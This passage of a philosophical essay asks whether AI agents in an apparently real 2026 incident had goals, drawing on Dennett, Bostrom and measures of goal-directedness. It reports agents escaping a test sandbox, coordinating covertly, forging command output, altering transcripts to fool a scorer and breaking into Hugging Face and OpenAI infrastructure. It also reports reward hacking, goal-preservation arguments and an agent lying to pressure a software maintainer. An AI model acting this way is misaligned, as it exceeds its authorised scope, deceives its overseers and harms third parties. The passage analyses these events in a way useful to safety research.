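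The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a powerful AI could kill us if it gave our interests no weight. They disagree about whether that weight would be exactly zero, and about what an AI would value if it were small but positive. Neither side had an experiment that could settle this, and people's estimates were unstable. Another participant first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, then lowered it to about 20%.

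Today's models have since added some evidence, but people interpret it differently. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel (2026) hosted in November, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat us and how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice. A chatbot may give a kind answer because it is concerned for the user or because it has learned how a kind person writes, and the two look much the same in ordinary conversation.

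An AI might also spare people without being kind. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. In the example, an agent with w = 0 that loses five points whenever it disobeys would choose plan B if told to do no harm. It would do so even when unobserved if it valued obedience for its own sake and didn't just fear getting caught. Such an agent would be indifferent to people but not dangerous in the way Soares describes, as long as its instructions covered the harm and it kept valuing obedience.

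### Whether a general intelligence would question an absurd goal

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford, argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that the idea of a superintelligent AI destroying us in pursuit of a silly goal contradicts itself. They begin with the chess engine, which never notices that a game is pointless because its goal is fixed in advance and every position it will meet is a legal one. An AI that acts in the real world has to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for. When people's plans keep failing, they can step back and ask whether the obstacle is technical or the plan itself makes no sense.

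Archer and Suhendra see this stepping back as part of pursuing a goal in the real world. They think a truly general intelligence would stop to clarify a command that had absurd consequences. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and can't experience the story itself as absurd. So they see the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence of the limits of AI's generality, not of rogue AI.

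Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding its instructions. An agent could know exactly what its developers meant, recognise that its own goal looks ridiculous to them, and still pursue it. Clarifying a command makes sense only for an agent that wants to do what the other person had in mind. Critics are right, though, that an AI asked for paperclips has understood very little if it fails to grasp that the person also wants to stay alive, and that a more intelligent AI should do better.

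Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. We may call this irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. He may also understand why we call it irrational, but that doesn't make him care about next Tuesday's pain.

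An agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goal. If a paperclip-making AI considered valuing human happiness instead, it would judge the change by its current goal and find it bad, because its future self would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. People who decide to have a child may expect to come to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children yet. Reflection can therefore change a goal, but only if something the agent already values favours the change.

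Archer and Suhendra could reply that an AI that never questions its goals is not truly general, however capable it is. The disagreement is then partly about definitions. Bostrom deliberately leaves this richer kind of rationality out of his definition of intelligence, because a system without it could still be very powerful. The break-in supports that choice. Agents wrote that their user had authorised attacks only on the target server, then attacked Hugging Face anyway. Archer and Suhendra may be right that this shows a failure to reflect, but the agents still got into the company's servers.

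### How rewarding high scores could produce an indifferent agent

An AI that follows its instructions to the letter can still be badly misaligned, because misalignment is the difference between what people want and what the AI pursues. After an incident, people sometimes defend the AI's goals by saying that it only did what it was told. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident*, replies that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". The paperclip maximiser, the standard thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make more paperclips, also does what someone told it to do. Alexander wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their reports, and assumed that the agents' instructions did not rule out hacking other companies. In fact, the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness, so the agents did not do what they were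 told.

Alexander also answers people who thought that language models had made the paperclip story obsolete. They argued that a model that only predicts text has no goals, and that it will be nice if developers tell it to imitate a nice assistant. Drawing on the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Alexander replies that this was true of early models, but that companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and games. That training would instil the goals of succeeding at the present task, repeating whatever earned rewards before, and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general.

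One of Alexander's examples is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. No one wanted this, and it didn't help the user. It looks more like a habit than a plan, so it is better evidence that training can instil unintended behaviour than that training instils goals.

Christiano gave a similar account in November 2026. According to Field's description of the lectures, Christiano and Hinton called training on human ratings a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had already described an agent that subverted its environment because a badly specified reward led it to prioritize reward signals over other measures of success.

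The two plans show how this could produce indifference in a model that started out caring. Suppose the grader sees the task score but not the harm. A model with w = 0.2 picks plan B and receives 99. Occasionally it tries plan A and receives 100, and reinforcement learning makes A slightly more likely next time. Over many tasks, the training gradually removes any concern that lowers the score. A grader that notices the harm and deducts more than one point for it would push the model towards B, but it might also teach the model to hide the harm. Christiano's example of where this leads was a test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude "ran into humans as an obstacle." When the maintainer of a software project resisted it, the agent lied and invented another user to pressure the maintainer.

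According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence.

The break-in fits this account fairly well, but not completely. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing where they were not allowed, and most of the attackers were looking for a way to pass. Yet some agents refused to take part, and others joined the attack but ruled out steps they considered unethical, such as deleting Hugging Face's machines. An agent with w = 0 would hold back like this only if it expected the action to interfere with its own goals or if it was following a rule. If neither was the case, the agent gave some weight to harm, though for most of the agents that weight was too small to keep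 them from attacking.

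## The view that there are only processes and no motives

An agent can only give weight to harm if it favours some outcomes over others. Many people who followed the Hugging Face break-in think that AI agents don't favour any outcome, and that observers read goals into a process that has none.

The argument intensified at the end of August 2026, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the break-in as the rise and fall of agent "civilizations". In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the technology columnist Olson (2026) objects to Patel's speculation about the agents' frustration and his comparison of two of them to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Olson holds that AI systems have no wants or needs. A scientist could describe a viral infection in the same heroic style, since it also involves complex interactions and coordination, but nobody would conclude that viruses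 have motives.

### One model, run 1,200 times

The writer Eryk Salvaggio argues for this view in detail in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Nearly all of the "1,200 agents" were copies of one model, though the phrase may suggest 1,200 different systems. Chance and different inputs make the copies vary, but their shared training keeps them within a narrow range. For example, language models asked for a creative short story often write about a man named Elias in a lighthouse. So if hundreds of copies settle on the same plan, they have not judged it independently and may all be making the same mistake.

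Salvaggio then argues that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers favours words like "perhaps", which leave many continuations open, over words like "nope", which close them off. The usual measure of this openness is entropy. If four possible next words each have a 25% chance, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The longer a model keeps writing, the more likely it is to reach the reward, so training favours text that keeps going.

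On this account, the agents' notes and plans were just more of that text. An early note used "perhaps" to introduce the idea that the answer might be online, and the model predicted the next words from there. Salvaggio writes, "The language does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning". The message board is not very surprising either, because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, and agents already use notes to carry information from one session to the next.

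The rest of the explanation is that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, many tasks were impossible, and the package service gave agents a way onto the internet. Salvaggio calls the agents a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a critical term for language models that portrays them as repeating patterns from their training text.

The point about copies is a good reason not to call the agents a civilization, or to count their agreement as 1,200 separate opinions. It doesn't show the model had no motive, since 1,200 copies of a greedy person would all be greedy. Salvaggio also says the agents had "no way to quit", which isn't literally true, since they could submit whatever they had, and some stayed out of the attack. But OpenAI similarly criticizes its own test for offering no "safe exit" from an impossible task.

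Salvaggio's claim about language is a bigger problem for the view. If the written reasoning is the reasoning, then a written statement that the scorer reads transcripts changed what an agent did next, much as a belief changes what a person does.

### Whether critics deny motives, feelings or the word "rogue"

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, compares an agent's long loop of prompts and actions to telephone, the game in which a whispered sentence gets garbled as it passes down a line. The loop garbles the goal that people intended in the same way. A reader objected that the agents persistently pursued a few technical goals rather than drifting at random. The message board might explain some of this persistence, because a garbled goal that one agent posted could spread to the rest.

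Newport disagrees with Salvaggio about the chains of thought. Newport thinks the agents were probably rationalising after the fact with clichés from their training text, and cites studies in which models invented plausible reasoning unrelated to how they had reached their answers. If Newport is right, METR's table of reasons is weak evidence of why the agents attacked.

In an earlier post, Newport also called it "nonsensical" to suppose that a language model might develop malicious intent, given its "static architecture". A model's weights do stay the same while it works. But a chess program also stays the same during a game, and in Dennett's example its human opponent still does well to ask what it is aiming at. An agent is also not entirely static, because the text that the scaffolding feeds back to the model keeps growing.

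The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is mainly concerned with feelings, says in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports a further worry that people who ascribe human qualities to bots without experiences may decide that the bots are conscious and deserve legal rights. When an agent writes "OH MY GOD!", the words are poor evidence that it is excited. An agent can also spend its last budget on an experiment for others without understanding death.

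None of this rules out goals. Seth's paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* counts goal-directed planning as one aspect of intelligence, and accepts that AI systems have functional properties associated with intelligence. The comparison with water therefore goes further than Seth's objection requires. It also makes the agents sound more like ordinary software than they are, because no engineer explicitly programmed them to attack Hugging Face.

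Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, denies that the agents had intent. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Khlaaf argues that OpenAI put agents with hacking tools into an insecure environment and failed to monitor them. Khlaaf compares this to Chernobyl, where the nuclear reaction got out of control but nobody thinks the power plant was intelligent. Khlaaf adds that the agents' messages resemble hacker forums from the early 2000s, so investigators should examine the training data and the rewards before they infer intent. METR's agreed scope kept it from examining the training data and the rewards.

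Yet Khlaaf also says that the models were "pursuing an objective they have been trained to do". Other critics of the word "rogue" use similar language. Deven Desai, a law professor, writes in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue, but he also describes software that will try every option to achieve its goal unless someone specifies the limits. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had malicious goals of its own.

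Much of this criticism is aimed at the claim that the agents were malicious, which the indifference view also rejects. In a piece for the Brussels university VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms says the agents had no malicious intentions and simply took actions that raised their score without anyone noticing. But attacking Hugging Face could not raise any agent's score. If rewards explain the attack, they must be rewards from training that left the agents with a tendency to pursue high scores. Such a tendency is a desire under Güver's definition.

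Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a reader who instead places the motive in the instructions, saying "the only intent comes from the prompt". But the agents in this case were instructed to use only the specified weakness, so the intention to break into another company can't have come from the prompt.

### Older warnings about animals and programs

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals in the nineteenth century, when books were full of anecdotes about clever pets. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, and over time it came to repeat the movement. A visitor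 who saw only the result might have thought that the dog understood latches. Khlaaf's request for the training data follows the same principle, since the history of a behaviour can show how little understanding it requires.

Morgan later added that the rule allows an explanation that appeals to a higher faculty when we have independent evidence of that faculty. AI agents write working software and find previously unknown security flaws, so we have such evidence that they can plan over many steps. We have no comparable evidence that they feel excitement. Morgan's rule therefore supports Seth's objection better than it supports the claim that agents have no goals.

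The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra disliked any talk of programs wanting, knowing or expecting things. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he objected even to the word "bug", because it suggests that the error crept in while the programmer wasn't looking, when the programmer made it. He could offer programmers a better alternative to such metaphors, proving from a program's text what it would do. No one can do this with the billions of weights in a language model, so people who stop using such metaphors for language models have less to replace them with.

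The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that a very simple machine can appear to have emotions. *Vehicles* (1984) describes an imaginary cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the cart swerves away, as if afraid. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it, as if attacking. Braitenberg warned that people who see only the behaviour tend to imagine a much more complicated mechanism.

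The carts also suggest a way to check whether talk of goals adds anything. If we put a pane of glass in front of the lamp, the "aggressive" cart will keep driving into the glass, whereas OpenAI's agents often found another way when they met an obstacle.

### The break-in without mental vocabulary

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it is extremely hard to talk about the incident without anthropomorphising language. It can be done, although the result is clumsy:

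In training, software scored the model's outputs and adjusted the model's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones became more likely. Some of those outputs contained commands that probed the network or opened hidden files. Some training tasks connected several copies of the model through a messaging tool, and the adjustments made messages to other copies more likely even when the tool was missing.

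In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of a model on ExploitGym without its usual filters and monitoring. On the many impossible tasks, no command returned a flag. The scaffolding added each result to the input, and the model produced another command. The longer this continued, the more often the commands reached outside the sandbox. One copy's output put a request for help into a directory name. The package service returned this name to other copies, whose outputs then included replies.

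The published paper on ExploitGym entered some inputs through the same service. Outputs then included the false claim that the scorer would read transcripts, which spread through the board. In copies that received the claim, commands that altered transcripts or probed the scorer became more likely, and output continued after the correct flag had appeared. On 10 July, working credentials for Hugging Face reached the board. Commands containing them returned data, the data went back to the board, and similar commands, which no filter blocked, became more likely in hundreds of other copies.

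There is good evidence for parts of this view. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. The first trace in the package service was an accident, according to a passage from OpenAI's technical report that a reader quotes under Newport's post. On 8 May, an agent with no internet access tried to reach some linked documents, and the failed attempt left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file.

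However, the explanation depends on what the false sentence meant, since a string of random letters would not have had the same effect. We also need to know why the sentence led to commands for altering transcripts and not, for instance, to an apology. This is probably because training had favoured outputs that would raise the score if the sentences in the input were true. That explanation uses no mental words, but it describes very nearly what Dennett means by acting on a belief to achieve a goal.

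The explanation also leaves out why some copies of the same model refused to take part. Differences in their inputs presumably caused the refusals, but nobody has identified which differences.

### What the process explanation predicts

If this explanation is right, agents with solvable tasks and smaller budgets should cause far less trouble. A model with multi-agent training should also start leaving notes wherever its copies share writable storage, even if its task has nothing to do with hacking.

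Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, proposes an experiment that would test the last prediction. Researchers would first repair all of OpenAI's security mistakes, then give a large group of agents difficult, separate tasks and a safe place to leave messages. If the agents organised themselves again, bad security would explain their escape but not their cooperation. Rao also suggests changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping everything else the same. If replacing the reasoning with "working on it" made no difference to later actions, Newport would be right to distrust it. If the actions changed, the text was partly causing them, as Salvaggio claims.

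These experiments matter because anyone can redescribe behaviour mechanically after it has happened. Expectations formed beforehand are a better test, and on these the process view has a mixed record. Newport cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had been warned its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were unsurprised when one occurred. ExploitGym had also found that agents frequently used a different weakness from the one provided. But the warning was about missing safeguards against plans to get around restrictions, so the people who gave it were already thinking about what agents would try to do.

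The message board is harder to claim as a success for this view. Newport first explained the "swarm" as ordinary delegation, in which one agent starts others to keep its own input short. A correction on 1 September acknowledged that these were hundreds of separate agents, and added that training for cooperation might have made their communication "somewhat expected". Newport still called the messages between unrelated agents the most unexpected part of the incident, whereas Salvaggio, writing after the reports came out, did not find them unexpected. The two broadly agree about the mechanism, so understanding it was evidently not enough to determine whether to expect a message board.

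People can reconcile almost any motive with an agent's behavior by assuming another belief, and almost any process explanation by assuming another trained tendency. Either kind of explanation gains support only when it rules something out in advance.

### Why a simple mechanism does not exclude goals

Rao points out that the chemistry of ant trails doesn't make a trail "merely a chemical spill". Ants leave a scented chemical, a pheromone, as they walk, and tend to follow the strongest scent. In a 1989 experiment, Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a short and a long bridge between their nest and some food. Ants that took the short bridge returned sooner, so scent built up faster on that bridge, and soon most of the colony was using it. Each ant was only responding to scent, but someone who knew no chemistry could still have correctly predicted that the colony would take the shorter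 route.

The prediction can also fail. When the short bridge appeared only after a trail had formed on the long one, the colony mostly stayed on the long one. Predicting that requires knowing about the pheromone. So a description in terms of goals can accurately predict a wide range of cases but fail in others, where a description of the mechanism predicts better.

The ant example shows that calling an AI agent's behaviour "only text prediction" doesn't settle whether the agent has motives. It doesn't prove that agents do have them, since few people would say that an ant colony wants a shorter walk. Rao thinks that planning clearly occurred in the break-in, and that the agents organised themselves to some extent, but that nobody has shown them inventing a final goal of their own. Critics who deny that the agents invented such a goal have good grounds, but they are wrong to treat this as a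 reason to deny the planning and self-organisation too.

### Causes that engineers can change

Defenders of the process view can reply by pointing to the repairs that followed the break-in. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly, and it now monitors the chain of thought in all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. No one had to decide what the agents wanted before making these changes. Attacks also dropped a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and scaffolding, which shows how much engineers can achieve without settling that question.

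Still, OpenAI uses both vocabularies. The four causes it gives for the misbehaviour include agents "adopting goals from one another", and it is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. In practice this means rewarding some outputs and not others. But engineers also have to see what a "GO" on a message board has in common with, say, a forged email from a manager. The text of the two is quite different, but an agent might take either one as permission.

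Some repairs also last longer than others. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, it also blocked a known route to extra privileges and removed exposed credentials. Agents regained internet access within days. OpenAI had fixed particular security holes without changing the training that made agents look for them.

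## The view that motives predict agents better than mechanisms do

Someone who knew nothing about the model's weights could have predicted that OpenAI's repairs in early July would not keep its agents off the internet for long, just by supposing that the agents wanted to get out and would keep looking for a way. People who defend talk of motives rely on cases like this. They accept that an agent is a program, but claim that we will be surprised less often if we ask what it wants.

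Patel divides his history of the break-in into three "civilizations" of agents. Those in the first left one another notes during training, and those in the second attacked Hugging Face. The third ran on a newer, more capable model, found the message board the second had left behind, and took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Imagining events from the agents' side, Patel guesses that by the time they looked for help, they had spent what would feel to a person like a week of fruitless effort.

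Some readers complained that a bunch of programs has no more desires than a CPU thread. In an addendum, Patel replies that people may call the agents programs if they prefer, but these programs gained administrator access to a research cluster. He says that if he met an alien species that set up a secret channel, organised itself into a hierarchy and made sacrifices for shared goals, he would call it a civilization without hesitation. He sees no value in avoiding the language of intention when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". He thinks that, whatever words we use, we should worry that smarter models might cheat in similar ways and manipulate the training of their successors.

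One can retell the break-in without mental words, though clumsily, so "impossible" is too strong. But that retelling came after the events, and it still had to mention what a false sentence about the scorer meant. The better defence of motives is that knowing them lets us predict more.

### What a human-like model predicted

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that we can predict AIs much better by treating them as human-like than by treating them as stochastic parrots. A year earlier, he had argued that models tend to act like people because they learn from human text and because developers deliberately give them a personality.

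Goedecke concedes that both views fit the facts of the break-in, but he points to four things that happened on the message board: some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, some worked on tasks that benefited only the group, a hierarchy of planners and executors formed, and a few agents argued or refused. He argues that the single assumption that agents behave roughly like humans accounts for all four, whereas someone who thinks of agents only as computer programs needs a new theory for each. People might object that a parrot trained on human writing would of course act like a human. Goedecke thinks anyone who says this has unknowingly accepted his view.

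We can attribute motives to something without assuming it has an inner life. We say that Amazon "wants" something even if no one who works there wants it. We say that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king because this explains a move better than saying it is multiplying floating-point numbers. It is reasonable to say Hamlet wants justice, even though he is only words on a page.

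Goedecke also compares track records. He says his own side arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009, while the other side was still making fun of the idea of working agents in April 2025. He admits in a footnote that this is partly unfair, since someone can be wrong about what agents will be able to do and right that they aren't much like people. The 2009 prediction comes from an essay by Yudkowsky about whether a society of rational people could defend itself against barbarians. It is also weaker than it looks, because the cooperation in that essay comes from good reasoning rather than any special resemblance to human beings.

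"Motives predict agents" can mean that we predict an agent by asking what a rational agent with its goal would do, or by asking what a person would do. The answers sometimes differ. Before the reports came out, Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, and doubted that agents with different tasks would join a conspiracy without at least some of them reporting it. This is a sensible expectation about people. If 1,200 employees learned of a crime at work, somebody would probably tell the boss. But none of the agents told anyone, and METR also noticed no free-riding, which is common in human groups.

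The rational model better explains why the agents stayed silent. An agent that wanted to pass the test and gave little weight to anyone else had no reason to alert a human, who might have stopped its run. But this model is worse at explaining why some agents left scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when nothing they learned could help them. Neither version explains all of the behavior, and someone who switches between them after the event can explain any outcome.

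### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a description picks out something real if it compresses what a system does and so lets us predict the system with little computation. On this view, a motive that helps us predict an agent in this way is not just a useful fiction.

Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if we send it dot by dot. If the dots form regular stripes, except for nine dots of the wrong colour, we could instead send a rule for the stripes, in perhaps 30 bits, and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, for a total of about 120 bits. On Dennett's view, the stripes are really there despite the errors, even if nobody has noticed them. If we pick the colour of every dot by tossing a coin, a rule for stripes will almost certainly save nothing, and there is no such pattern to find.

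Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their immediate neighbours. Certain groups of five live cells, called gliders, move one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that a glider will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, provided it meets nothing on the way, without working out the state of each cell. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in this sense, because they let us predict people without tracking their neurons, though we sometimes make mistakes.

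If Dennett is right, "it's only predicting the next word" is no better an objection to motives than "it's only cells switching on and off" is to gliders. But his test also rules out many things, including his example of a lectern, because saying that the lectern has a desire takes extra words and doesn't help predict anything new.

The agents are a much better case for this view. Among other things, they forged the output of commands, tried to swap their target programs for easier ones and broke into a company's servers. These actions have little in common as strings of text, but we can explain much of all three by saying that the agents wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts.

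Dennett accepts that, on his view, two interpretations might compress someone's behaviour equally well while making different mistakes, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. METR's analysis sorted agents by their main reason for joining the attack, but for some agents there may be no fact about which reason was the main one.

### How much philosophers claim

Some philosophers who defend such talk claim less than Dennett. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the systems we talk to "at least quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that interpretivists offer this definition as a theory of belief itself, whereas Chalmers only stipulates that it is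 what "quasi-belief" means. One of Congdon's examples is that Anthropic's Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

The prefix "quasi-" lets people discuss a model's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers goes further and identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the message board had about 1,200 quasi-agents, although Salvaggio is right that nearly all of them ran on one model. Two of them could have different quasi-beliefs because they had read different messages.

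Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have genuine beliefs, desires and intentions. They first consider whether anything inside a model represents the world. Different theories require an internal state to carry information about a thing, be caused by it, mirror its structure, or have the function of tracking it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of all these theories. They then ask whether models are robustly disposed to act, as something with desires would be. They find some evidence for this, particularly from games in which the best move depends on what others do, but conclude that the data are inconclusive. They first circulated the paper in 2024, when few agents could work on one task for days. The break-in is relevant to the second question because the agents kept pursuing the same thing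 through many changes of method.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a critic who calls a model's beliefs superfluous, because next-word prediction already explains its output, has to show that the two explanations compete and that the critic's is better. In people, explaining what someone does by their neurons doesn't obviously compete with explaining it by their beliefs. Next-word prediction is also a poor explanation in one respect, because it fits anything a model might write.

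Psychologists tell a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble. They ask where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it keeps track of what people believe, we can predict that it will also cope with quite different stories about mistaken people. We can't predict this from knowing only that the model predicts the next word. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a critic who predicts that the model will fail once the details change is relying on a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model that predicts the next word may or may not do this.

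This is a good answer to "it's just text prediction", but not to every process explanation. Khlaaf asked for the training data and the rewards, and a detailed training history could predict a great deal. Grzankowski and colleagues also concede to the critics that training plausibly explains why models describe experiences, whether or not they have any, because models learn from text full of people describing theirs. Their position, "modest inflationism", therefore recommends much more caution about attributing consciousness to models than about attributing beliefs and desires. It allows us to attribute beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, for instance as internal states that represent something and play the right part in causing behaviour. They grant that this account may be incomplete as a theory of human belief, but say that a model that satisfies it still has a simpler kind of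 mental state.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes three ways to see language models: as mindless machines, as mere role-players whose mental states are as fictional as those of a character in a novel, or as minimal cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Shevlin finds the second view unstable. We can predict an improvised character because an actor really intends to play it. If nothing in the model intends anything, we need another explanation for why our predictions succeed.

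Shevlin also separates "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which depend mostly on what it does. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many can still work out how an object would look when rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, so imagery is a fairly deep concept, as is nausea. Wanting is shallower. If a colleague keeps buying lottery tickets, we don't need to examine her brain to say that she wants to win. Saying that an agent wanted to pass a test therefore assumes much less about how the model works inside than saying that it was delighted.

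The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have disagreed, because he thought that beliefs are inner representations with a particular structure. On that view, a system could behave just like a believer and have no beliefs. Shevlin replies that whether such a system has beliefs may depend on what we are studying. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell. A theory of vertebrate vision has to mention the vertebrate type, but a theory of animal vision has to cover both. There may likewise be a general kind of belief that people and models share, although he leaves this open.

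DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to AI systems too freely, and Dennett ascribed them even to a chess computer. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model's cover almost everything people write about, combine with one another and can guide action in the world. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence. The agents' belief about the scorer was belief-like because it guided days of work, though less so because each agent would have lost it when its run ended.

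### Ten forks and a charger

We can calculate how strongly an agent's behaviour supports a motive over other explanations. Suppose an agent comes to ten forks in a maze and each time takes the path that leads to a charger. One hypothesis is that it has the goal of reaching the charger but sometimes makes mistakes, so it takes the right path with probability 0.9. Another is that it chooses at random, taking each path with probability 0.5. Each time it takes the path to the charger, the odds in favour of the goal are multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten such choices multiply them by 1.8^10, or about 357.

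The charger was always on the left, so an agent with a habit of turning left nine times in ten would have produced the same ten choices with the same probability. The evidence therefore doesn't favour the goal over the habit.

If the charger was on the left at only five of the forks, the habit model predicts those five choices as well as the goal model does. At the other five the agent turned right, which had a probability of 0.9 under the goal model and 0.1 under the habit model. Each of these five forks favours the goal model by 9 to 1, so together they favour it by 9 to the fifth power, or 59,049 to 1.

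| Where the charger was | Goal against chance | Habit against chance | Goal against habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at all ten forks | 357 to 1 | 357 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Left at nine, right at one | 357 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Left at five, right at five | 357 to 1 | 1 to 165 | 59,049 to 1 |

The agent reached the charger every time in all three rows, so counting successes wouldn't tell the three apart. Telling a goal from a habit requires testing the agent in varied situations. In the last case, the results should lead even someone who initially thought the habit a thousand times more likely than the goal to favour the goal by about 59 to 1.

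Perhaps the charger has a green lamp, though, and the agent goes towards green light. That habit fits all three rows. To test it, we would have to move the lamp away from the charger or see what the agent does when its battery is full.

The break-in included at least one choice of this kind. Agents that already had the flag carried on, as we would expect if they wanted to pass and not just to find the answer. But we can't multiply the odds by 1.8 or 9 for every agent, because copies of one model that read each other's messages don't choose independently.

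### Putting numbers on goals and intentions

While the forks compare one goal with one habit, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a set of goals with a set of habits. In its experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" looks up each move in a fixed table, based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such tables. An "agent" takes the best route to one of the balloons but may make mistakes. The calculation starts with even odds between the two descriptions and updates the odds after every move.

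When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the device description beat the agent description by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description won by about 940 to 1. The agent description also won, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach at all. A simple rule for turning when there is a wall ahead described a wall-following triangle better than a desire to avoid walls did, though the triangle might seem to have that desire.

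Being purely reactive doesn't count against a system in this calculation. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can pick strong moves without looking ahead. A description of its mechanism would mostly be an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

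In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description won easily if agents could change their goals with a small penalty in probability. Otherwise, the device description would have won. The result thus depended on what sort of agent the researchers had allowed for. An explanation based on motives can similarly be saved by adding a belief, but probability theory can penalise the addition. In one version of the method, each additional bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability. A belief that takes ten bits to state makes the hypothesis 1,024 times less likely at the start, and the hypothesis must make up for this by predicting better.

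MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. For a single decision, it is the average of

log(probability that the best-fitting goal model gave the choice) − log(probability by chance)

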